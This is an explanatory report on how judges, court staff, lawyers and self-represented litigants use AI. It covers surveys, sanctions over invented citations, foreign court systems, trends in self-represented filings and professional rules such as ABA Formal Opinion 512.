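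## How judges, law clerks and court staff use AI

Judges use AI mainly for the searching and reading that come before a ruling, work they also give to law clerks. Few let it decide anything. Some courts abroad go further and use software to group thousands of similar cases or draft parts of judgments, though a person still signs the judgments.

### What federal judges report

The best figures on American judges come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, it surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in the federal bankruptcy, trial and appeal courts. Only 112 (22.3%) replied.

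More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most widely used (38.4%), ahead of ChatGPT (28.6%). One judge had used Claude, and none had used Harvey.

| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, emails and other documents not filed in a case | 7.3% |
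| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The question received 110 answers, so 1.8% represents two judges. Sampling error could shift the larger percentages by up to nine points either way, and the low response rate could skew them more. If the judges who did not reply were half as likely to use AI as those who did, about 38% of judges overall would be users.

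Some judges may also not think of their research software as AI. Fifteen judges reported using one of the named tools but said they did not use AI in their work. Three of the fifteen used a tool every week.

Law clerks and other chambers staff seem to use AI somewhat more than judges do. The judges reported that staff in 39.8% of chambers used it for legal research. This is probably an undercount, since some judges wrote that they did not know what their staff did. A third of judges allow their staff to use AI, 38% forbid or discourage it, and 24% have no official policy.

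Other surveys give less information about how common AI use is. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts report in which every judge used generative AI, but the Center had picked early adopters. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that 94% of salaried judges took part in a British survey, which found that they were open to AI but cautious, rather than how much they used it.

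### From summaries to sorted filings

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, feeds a case's documents into an AI tool and gets a timeline and a summary of each side's arguments within seconds. The Prompt, drawing on an interview in the Washington Post, reports that this used to take his clerks an hour. Eight such summaries a week would free a full day of a clerk's time, minus the time needed to check them. In *Judges On AI*, Alan Albright, another federal judge in Texas, also sees a use for AI in organising material for hearings and opinions, which would leave judges more time for the issues the parties dispute.

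Legal research is the most common use and one of the riskiest. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI tool's memo were fake. The judge did not know which tool it was or whether it used retrieval.

A few judges use chatbots to work out what words mean. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT and other models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He published his questions and the answers in a separate opinion, so that anyone who disagreed could criticise them. Daniel Ho of Stanford says in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that people wrongly treat such models as "a lookup engine for American English". Companies train and adjust the models to give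 a certain kind of answer, so a reply is not a direct sample of how people talk.

Routine orders, such as one that reschedules a hearing, are the easiest to hand over to AI for drafting. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) lists acceptable uses that include drafting routine administrative orders, searching and summarising depositions, exhibits and briefs, and doing legal research with a tool that draws on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal sources. In March 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a pilot with Learned Hand, a start-up that makes AI for legal work.

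India has gone further than most countries in using AI for transcripts and translation. Since November 2025, trial courts in the state of Kerala have had to use Adalat AI, a speech recognition tool, to record witness testimony, which judges and staff used to write or type themselves. India's Supreme Court has used software to translate its judgments into regional languages since 2019, and human translators check the results. A wrong word in a transcript is often harder to catch than a citation to a fake case, because nobody can check the transcript unless the court has kept the recording.

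Sorting filings is the court clerk's equivalent of document review. When a lawyer files a complaint electronically, court staff have to check the case number, label the document, record the parties and send it to the right queue. Since about 2018, the clerk's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, has used software that reads each filing, enters the ones it can identify with confidence and leaves the rest to staff. Scheduling depends less on language models because ordinary court software can already find a free courtroom, and the hard part is getting the lawyers on both sides to agree on a date.

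### Two orders withdrawn

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders containing AI-produced errors that lawyers in the cases, not the courts, had spotted. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had ruled in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools. The errors listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* include misquoted state law, invented quotations and people who had no part in the case.

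In a letter that October, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the rules of both the chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Both judges said their chambers normally put each draft through several reviews, including a citation check, but that someone had filed an early draft before those reviews.

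The two letters, dated a day apart, describe the lapse in nearly identical sentences, and neither explains how an unreviewed draft came to be filed. The New Jersey opinion stayed on the record for about three weeks. The Mississippi court replaced its order after three days and at first called the errors "clerical".

Neals had told staff about his ban on generative AI only orally, and has now put it in writing. The ban cannot be total, because the citation checker his clerks use also contains AI. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently and attach a printout of each case it cites. The printouts would expose an invented case, but not an invented party or a misquoted statute, so the second clerk is the more useful safeguard. However, the extra review takes up clerk time that AI was supposed to save.

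Other judges thought a ban was an overreaction. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* quotes Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who uses AI routinely and trains other judges, advising courts to "run towards technology". A ban is also hard to enforce, as shown by the New Jersey intern who used AI despite two bans.

Known errors of this kind by judges are still rare. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026, involving 509 lawyers, 803 people without a lawyer and 16 judges. But judges also write far fewer documents than the parties do, and a lawyer who suspects the judge of using AI may hesitate to say so. Appeal courts can raise the issue more easily. According to a February 2026 headline in Lawyer Ex Machina's *Can AI Do This Newsletter?*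 (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called out a trial judge's use of AI in a footnote.

### Opinions written with AI

Errors reveal only careless uses of AI, because a well-checked opinion drafted by a model would look like any other. Researchers have therefore used detectors, programs trained on pairs of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions an informal analysis in which Denain looked for AI text in federal court opinions and other public documents.

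Some of the opinions a detector flags may be false alarms. Suppose 3% of opinions contain text written by AI, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 37 of every 1,000 opinions, and about ten of those would be false alarms. Researchers can estimate the false alarm rate by running the detector on opinions from before 2022. They can't use the detector to tell whether the judge or a law clerk used the model, or whether the model supplied the reasoning or only edited the prose.

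In *Against AI-Shaming v2*, posted on 4 December, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2026) discussed the rise of AI-written judicial opinions. In an earlier post, which Willison (2026) quotes in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, he argued that important people constantly have others write for them, and that everyone knows this and ignores it. He concluded that if society shames ordinary people for using AI, it should also shame the powerful for using staff.

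Judges illustrate this double standard, because many have for decades signed opinions that law clerks drafted. The argument is strongest for judges who have no law clerk, a situation one judge reported in the federal survey. A model may be the closest they can get to the help that better-funded colleagues take for granted.

A law clerk who drafts an opinion has usually read the file, can explain why a case is cited, and will admit to doubts if the judge asks. The judge chose the clerk and learns over a year where that clerk tends to go wrong. The judge can also question a model about its draft, but, as with AI judges, the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Whether an AI draft is acceptable therefore depends less on its source than on what the judge does with it, which readers of the opinion can't see.

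### Courts abroad

| Country | System | What the software does | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Victor and MARIA, at the Supreme Federal Court | Sorts appeals by legal issue; drafts summaries and reports | A judge |
| China | Shenzhen courts' language model | Helps at 85 steps of a case, including drafting | A judge |
| Germany | OLGA in Stuttgart, Frauke in Frankfurt | Groups similar claims; suggests standard passages | A judge |
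| Estonia | Payment order procedure | Processes undisputed debts by fixed rules | A court official |

Brazil's courts have about 80 million pending cases, which gives them a strong reason to automate. Victor, which the Supreme Federal Court began developing in 2018, checks whether an appeal raises an issue the court has already listed for a single binding ruling. MARIA, a generative system introduced in December 2024, drafts summaries of decisions and reports on appeals. In 2023 the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, investigated a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge blamed a member of staff. A 2025 resolution of the council requires human review and makes the judge responsible for the result, but lets the judge decide whether to mention the AI in the decision.

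Shenzhen's system covers more of a case than any of the others. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* reports that it handles steps in almost all of the city's civil and commercial cases. The paper also notes concerns that judges rely on it too much and that responsibility for errors is unclear. China's Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may not replace judges and that its output is only for reference, but judges with many cases waiting still have a strong incentive to sign a plausible draft.

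Germany's tools do less, and it is easier to see why they work. After the diesel emissions scandal, thousands of car owners brought nearly identical claims. OLGA extracts facts such as the engine type from the lower court's ruling and the parties' submissions, so judges can group appeals that depend on the same issue. Frauke does something similar for claims over delayed flights. It extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, then offers passages from earlier judgments for the judge to choose from. IBM estimates that OLGA cuts the time per case by more than half, though IBM helped build the tool.

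Such a tool would help if 10,000 households sued the refrigerator maker over spoiled food, because the court would have to decide a few common questions and then decide which answer applies to each household. It would not help with the compressor case, which is one of a kind.

The best-known foreign example, Estonia's "robot judge", does not exist. In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia was designing one for claims under €7,000, and other outlets and many academic articles repeated the story. Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in 2022 that there had never been such a project or even the ambition to create one. Estonia does have a largely automated procedure for undisputed debts, but it applies fixed rules, a court official is in charge, and a claim leaves the procedure if the debtor objects.

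### The AI arbitrator

Private arbitration has gone further than any of these courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs out-of-court proceedings, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who agree to use it. It handles only cases argued entirely in writing, so nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. The Association developed it using more than 1,500 of its past construction awards.

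The system first summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summary. It then analyses the dispute and drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, and signs the award.

The corrections are a good idea because the parties know the facts best and will notice omissions an arbitrator would miss. Bridget McCormack, the Association's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, has argued that people want above all to know that someone has understood their side. The arbitrator's review is harder to assess, because an arbitrator who reads only the draft may accept its mistakes, as the law students sometimes did with the default judgment tool.

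There is little evidence on the results. The Association expected lower costs and faster awards, but it was forecasting the performance of its own product. The most useful figure would be how often arbitrators change who wins or how much the winner gets. Court challenges would be less informative, since American courts rarely overturn an arbitration award even when the arbitrator made a legal error. Even excellent results would come from simple disputes whose parties chose the system, so they would not show that it could handle the compressor case, where the engineer's testimony matters.

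### Rules for judges

The US federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since 31 July 2025. The judiciary declined to give FedScoop a copy, so the public knows it mainly through a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025). The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution when using it on new legal questions. Users should verify everything a model produces and remain accountable for it. The guidance recommends only that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, so the parties to a case may never learn of it.

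These are recommendations, and firmer rules have been slow to arrive. The best-known federal proposal, Rule 707, concerns machine-generated evidence, not how judges work. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's main rulemaking project on AI. In New York, state senator Michelle Hinchey has introduced a bill to prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in their rulings, according to the Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Such a ban would still let judges use AI and check its output.

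Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023 and revised since, describes AI as potentially useful for summarising text and administrative work. It warns judges to keep confidential information out of public chatbots and does not recommend AI for legal research or analysis. Research is the most common use among the American judges in the survey, although many of them use Westlaw's tools rather than a general chatbot. In 2025 a British tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents in a dispute he decided without a hearing, and said the decision was his own.

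The European Union has gone furthest towards binding law. Its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. The class also covers similar tools in out-of-court dispute resolution, so it would probably include an AI arbitrator sold in Europe. Providers will have to manage risks, keep records, document the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

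The EU AI Act does not class purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, as high-risk. It also exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A program that sorts passengers' claims by length of flight delay might qualify for this exemption. It is less clear whether a program that suggests passages for the judgment would qualify, because the choice of passage can decide who wins.

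Rules on AI use also affect which tools judges get to know. Ho and Martin find judges' current options unsatisfactory and propose that the judiciary run a secure sandbox where courts could test the strongest models. This seems sensible, since a judge who has tried only an old chatbot can't tell what a good tool does well or where it fails.

### Changed tasks and unchanged posts

Law clerks already use AI to help with first-pass research, summaries and timelines, and occasionally with drafting. Court clerks use it to help label filings and, in some places, to help transcribe and translate. There is little public evidence that courts have cut jobs as a result. The survey of federal judges covered their AI use, training, policies and attitudes, but not their staffing.

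Because of how courts employ people, AI is more likely to lead to job cuts among court clerks than among law clerks. If AI saves a judge's two law clerks a tenth of their time, the saving is only a fifth of a post, too little to cut a job. The judge is more likely to ask for a second draft or a closer reading of the file. In a clerk's office with 50 people entering filings, saving the same proportion of time would free up five posts, which the office could cut without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. This would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary hiring freeze.

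Courts may also need the hours for other work. Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026) warns that AI could swamp courts with more cases by making lawsuits easier to file. A court on a fixed budget has to process those cases with its existing staff.

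## AI in court filings, by lawyers and by people without one

Lawyers and people who represent themselves write most of what a court reads, and both now use AI to do it. Surveys give a rough idea of how many lawyers use it. Court records show some of what happens when an AI-written document contains errors. They show less clearly whether people now use AI where they would once have hired a lawyer.

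### How many lawyers use AI

Thomson Reuters, which sells the research service Westlaw and the AI tool CoCounsel, runs one of the largest surveys. In its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 40% of respondents said their organisations used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The organisations included law firms, tax firms, companies and government bodies. Thomson Reuters puts the figure for law firms alone at 41%, up from 28%.

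The Daily Record (2026) reports from the same survey that 55% of law firms use general-purpose tools, which is hard to reconcile with the 41% figure. Either the 55% covers only firms that already use AI, or it includes lawyers who use a chatbot their firm has never formally adopted. The second explanation is plausible because more than half of the professionals surveyed said they personally used generative AI.

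Other surveys give very different figures. Ironclad, which sells contract software, surveyed 822 people in law firms and in-house departments. Its *State of AI in Legal* (2026) reports that 92% use AI for legal work, up from 69% in 2025. The 2024 figure was 74%, and since AI use is very unlikely to have fallen in 2025, the mix of respondents probably changes from year to year. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025) cites a much lower figure from an American Bar Association survey, in which about 21% of law firms used AI tools made specifically for legal work.

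These figures measure different things. One survey may count a lawyer who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email as a user, while another counts only firms that have adopted a tool. Companies that sell legal software also have a reason to show that adoption is widespread. The 41% figure is more useful for understanding how firms work, and the 92% figure is closer to an upper limit on how many lawyers have tried AI.

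The surveys contain less detail on what lawyers use AI for. Ironclad's respondents rated contract review as the most valuable use. Thomson Reuters advertises that CoCounsel cuts time on document review, research and drafting by a third on average, which is within the range that randomised trials found for students. Few lawyers hand over whole assignments to AI. Furman's *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI* reports that only 15% of the more than 1,500 organisations in the Thomson Reuters survey used agents, and nearly a third had no plans to. Only 18% of respondents said their organisations measured the return on their AI spending, so most firms could not say how much time it saves them.

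### Invented cases and the penalties for citing them

The first famous failure was Mata v. Avianca in 2023. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and his lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. A federal judge in New York fined them and their firm $5,000. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had naively expected the story to warn other lawyers off the same mistake.

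Large law firms have also filed briefs with citations invented by AI. In May 2025 a retired judge overseeing part of a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm ordered K&L Gates, a firm with well over a thousand lawyers, and the smaller firm Ellis George to pay $31,100 over one such brief. In 2026 a lawyer on State Farm's side of another case filed several motions with nonexistent cases and made-up quotations. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* explains that a sanction one cent higher would have required a report to the State Bar of California, which disciplines lawyers.

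Penalties vary widely. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Another judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and required a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

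The client can also suffer. Buckley (2026), in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, describes the first two cases involving such citations to reach that court. The court dismissed one party's petition and struck another party's response from the record. But a false citation does not always lose a case, since the client may have been right for other reasons.

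### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used list of these incidents. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. An accusation from the other side is normally not enough for inclusion, although Charlotin includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

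On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Charlotin had counted 1,352 in April, so the list has been growing by four or five cases a day. Earlier, when it had 712 cases, about 90% dated from 2025, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. In a separate count, Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found a sevenfold increase during 2025.

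People without a lawyer account for about 60% of the incidents in the April 2026 count cited earlier, and lawyers for 38%. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, found that in the lawyers' cases the offending document usually came from the plaintiff's side. This may be because companies are more often defendants and can afford firms with more people to check a brief.

These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. The 1,492 known cases would be 1.5% of the total if Americans had filed 100,000 such documents since 2023, and 0.015% if they had filed 10 million. The number of errors is also uncertain, because an invented case gets onto the list only if somebody looks it up and a judge then mentions it in a decision that Charlotin finds. A rising count could therefore mean that more people use AI, that users have become more careless,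 or that opponents and judges have started to check.

For the same reason, the 60% does not show that people without a lawyer are more careless than lawyers. They may simply use AI more often. A lawyer can also look up a citation in Westlaw in about a minute, while someone without a subscription may not know where to look.

Thomson Reuters, which sells professional legal tools, argues in its *Hallucinations Report 2026* (2026) that consumer chatbots are much more likely to invent things than professional tools. Independent tests support this, but they also found false answers from the professional tools. The record is better evidence of lawyers' failure to check their filings than of differences between tools, since every lawyer in it could have caught a nonexistent case before filing.

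### Signs of AI in state courts

Researchers at Stanford collected complaints from four state courts to measure ordinary AI use as well as mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, reports that the share of examined complaints showing signs of AI drafting in Santa Clara County, California, rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases.

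AI detectors have trouble with legal writing because lawyers reuse many stock phrases. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore needed documents they knew AI had written, and took nearly 1,000 filings from Charlotin's list. They estimated how many new complaints looked more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT.

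The method probably misses some careful users of AI. The filings on the list come from people who didn't check their work, and a filing from a lawyer who thoroughly rewrote an AI draft would look less like those.

Among people without a lawyer in Santa Clara, the share of complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Among lawyers, it was about a third. The true gap may be smaller if the method detects AI more easily in the writing of people without a lawyer, since they make up most of Charlotin's list.

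Even so, lawyers probably wrote most of the AI-assisted complaints. The share of all complaints with signs of AI is only slightly higher than the share among lawyers' complaints, so people without a lawyer filed few of the complaints in the sample. If they filed a tenth of the sample, lawyers would have filed about four-fifths of the complaints with signs of AI.

### More people suing without a lawyer

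More people are appearing in federal court without a lawyer, as would be expected if AI lets people do without one. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases had at least one side without a lawyer, and then the share rose steeply.

| Fiscal year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of cases |
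|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Plaintiffs without lawyers account for the whole increase. The number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly. The rise was greatest in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the early work is telling a story clearly. There was almost no rise in patent and securities cases. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before 2023.

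*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a study of about 2.8 million federal cases, found much the same. ("Pro se" is the American term for representing oneself.) The share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff averaged 11.3% before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The share had been almost flat before the release, then climbed by about three percentage points a year with no clear jump at the start, as one would expect if people gradually learned what the tool could do.

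Neither study proves that AI caused the rise. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them. A change in legal aid funding or a wave of lawsuits over new government policies could also bring more people to court. Shah and Levy found one such case in Vermont, where a group of immigrants had chosen to file, though leaving Vermont out didn't change their results. The increase is so widespread that a purely local cause is unlikely.

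For more direct evidence, Shah and Levy ran the text of 200 complaints from each year through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. The single false alarm in 800 largely answers the first objection for this sample, although the sample contained few complaints by people without a lawyer. The second objection stands, so 18% is probably too low.

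Cohen-Sasson looked only at complaints by people without a lawyer and checked them for three features of AI prose: sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. About 10% of the newer complaints showed signs of AI, after subtracting the share of older complaints that already had these features. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 55% more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, so about 35% of their recent cases are in excess of the earlier rate, much more than the 10% that showed signs of AI. Either most people use AI in ways that leave no mark on the text, such as asking whether they have a claim, or something else explains part of the increase.

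The link between AI and rising filings is much weaker in state courts, which handle most American lawsuits. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that state civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, and suggests AI as a possible reason. The timing makes that unlikely, since the detector found AI text in only 1% of federal complaints from 2023. Contract disputes drove the rise. These include debt collection cases, which companies usually file through lawyers.

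### How the new cases end

More people get into court, but there is little sign that AI improves their chances. Shah and Levy found that among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. People without a lawyer won outright in fewer than 1% of cases in both periods.

Cohen-Sasson compared recent complaints that looked AI-written with others that did not, leaving out those on standard court forms.

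| Result | Looked AI-written | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| The judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| The case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| The plaintiff won, out of cases with a judgment for either side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins is not meaningful, because 6.4% is three wins in 47 cases. The differences in the first two rows are unlikely to be due to chance. The AI-like complaints did worse even though they cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4.

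Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are good at adding citations, but a federal complaint survives mainly on facts that make the claim plausible, which only the plaintiff knows. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could persuade someone with a weak claim to file it. Inexperience may matter too, since 79% of the AI-like complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the others. None of this shows that AI made any particular complaint worse, and some of these plaintiffs would otherwise have filed a poorer complaint or none at all.

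When the success rate stays the same and the number of cases rises, more people also get something. Among cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. The records do not show how much the plaintiffs received, and a company might pay a small sum to avoid the cost of a defence.

### Lost clients, new litigants and more to read

Most of the new self-represented plaintiffs probably would not have hired a lawyer. If people were replacing their lawyers with chatbots, the number of cases with lawyers should fall. Shah and Levy found that it stayed about level. Cohen-Sasson found that it fell by about 1,000 a quarter, or 3%, while cases by self-represented plaintiffs rose by about 2,300. Even if people using chatbots had filed all of the lost cases themselves, those cases would account for less than half of the rise in self-representation. In civil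 rights, one of the areas where self-representation grew most, cases with lawyers also increased. Some clients may still have left their lawyers and been replaced by new ones.

Courts excused 36% of self-represented plaintiffs from the filing fee, down from 42%, so these plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest people. But someone who can pay the $405 fee may still be unable to pay a lawyer for an hour. Many people who use AI would not have hired a law firm without it. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, told Focal News that many use it in place of internet searches or a trip to the library.

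AI-generated lawsuits make more work for the lawyers who have to answer them. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reported that lawyers for companies that manage home loans were finding fabricated citations and discredited arguments throughout these suits. A lawyer has to search for an invented case to establish that it does not exist. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, attorneys at Stradley Ronon recommend that companies assess every AI-assisted claim by a self-represented plaintiff early to control costs.

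The extra work for defence lawyers is small. Self-represented plaintiffs brought about 19,500 more federal cases in fiscal 2025 than in an average year from 2015 to 2022. If each took the defendant's lawyers 20 hours, the total would be about 390,000 hours, or a year's work for about 216 associates. State courts could add far more, but no comparable figures exist.

By the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case produced 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The number of cases also grew, so the total number of these entries per court had risen by 158%. Cases in which both sides had lawyers also produced 23% more entries, perhaps because AI makes it easier for lawyers to file another motion. Cases are not taking longer so far, which suggests that judges and their staff are absorbing the extra work.

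According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), federal magistrate judge Braswell and many colleagues find AI-assisted filings by people without a lawyer easier to rule on. A clear ten-page complaint can take less time to read than three pages of confused handwriting. But AI also makes it easy to file 200 pages. TechSpot reported that a judge in Minnesota lost patience with one litigant and ordered that any further filings be "shredded without any additional notice".

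Court records don't cover legal work done outside court. If a shop owner has a chatbot write a lease or a letter demanding payment instead of paying a lawyer $1,000, it won't appear in any docket. People can more easily do without a lawyer for these documents than for a federal lawsuit, so lawyers may already be losing more of this work than court filings suggest.

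## Professional rules on using AI and on who may give legal advice

Different rules apply when a shop owner has a chatbot write a lease and when the shop owner's lawyer does. The lawyer is licensed and owes duties to clients and courts, whatever software produced the draft. The company that runs the chatbot has no licence, and American states forbid anyone to practise law without one. These rules affect how much of the time saved must be spent on checking, who may do the checking, and whether a company can sell the result without a lawyer, but they don't prevent the use of AI for most exposed tasks.

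### What Formal Opinion 512 asks of lawyers

In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national organisation of American lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion explains what lawyers' existing duties require and adds no new ones. The states set the binding rules, but most follow the ABA's model rules closely.

The duty of competence allows lawyers to use AI if they have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the committee's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not reread them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding it accurate. AI could therefore do most of the reading in a due diligence project. But a lawyer may not rely on AI alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim.

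Tools that learn from what users type put confidentiality at risk, because information about one client could turn up in an answer to somebody else. Before entering a client's information into such a tool, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers can more easily use tools that keep each firm's data separate, but somebody still has to read the seller's terms and find out how it stores data. This mostly has to be done only once per tool, so the duty preserves little human work. Lawyers must tell a client about their use of AI if the client asks or if the output will influence an important decision, such as whether to settle, but they don't have to disclose every use.

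The duty of candour to the court requires lawyers to do much more checking. A lawyer may not make a false statement to a judge and must correct any already made, so the committee expects lawyers to check citations, quotations and arguments before filing. Checking a sample is not enough, because a single invented case can lead to a fine. Checking the 40 citations in a long brief at seven minutes each would take more than four and a half hours.

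Partners and managers have a supervisory duty to set a policy on AI, train staff and make sure they follow it. The ABA's rule on supervising non-lawyers has referred to "assistance" instead of "assistants" since 2012, which makes it easy to apply to software. A partner must review a model's draft just as they would a paralegal's. The rule doesn't require a person to write the first draft, so it protects the reviewer's job more than that of the paralegal or associate who used to do the drafting.

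### Fees for time that AI saved

It would be dishonest for a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for hours that nobody worked. The ABA committee gave the example of a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering the information for a court document into an AI tool. The lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours it would have taken to write the document without the tool. A lawyer normally may not bill a client for time spent learning a tool that the lawyer will use regularly.

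The committee warned that even with a fixed fee, where the client pays for a result, it may be unreasonable to charge the same amount when AI has made the work much quicker. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes most of the opinion but argues that it "misfires" on fees. The criticism seems right for fixed fees. A client who accepted a quote of $3,000 for a contract loses nothing if the firm finishes early, and a firm that must give up the whole saving has less reason to pay for a good tool and test it.

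In a later opinion, the Alabama State Bar put more weight on openness. It encouraged lawyers to use AI and told them to be open with clients about it to avoid inflated bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

### California's statute

California has turned some of these duties into law with Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI output, keep confidential information out of systems that outsiders can access, and tell the court when they have used AI for a document they submit. Lawyers already had general duties of competence and diligence, as a State Assembly committee noted in its analysis of the bill, so the disclosure rule is one of the larger changes.

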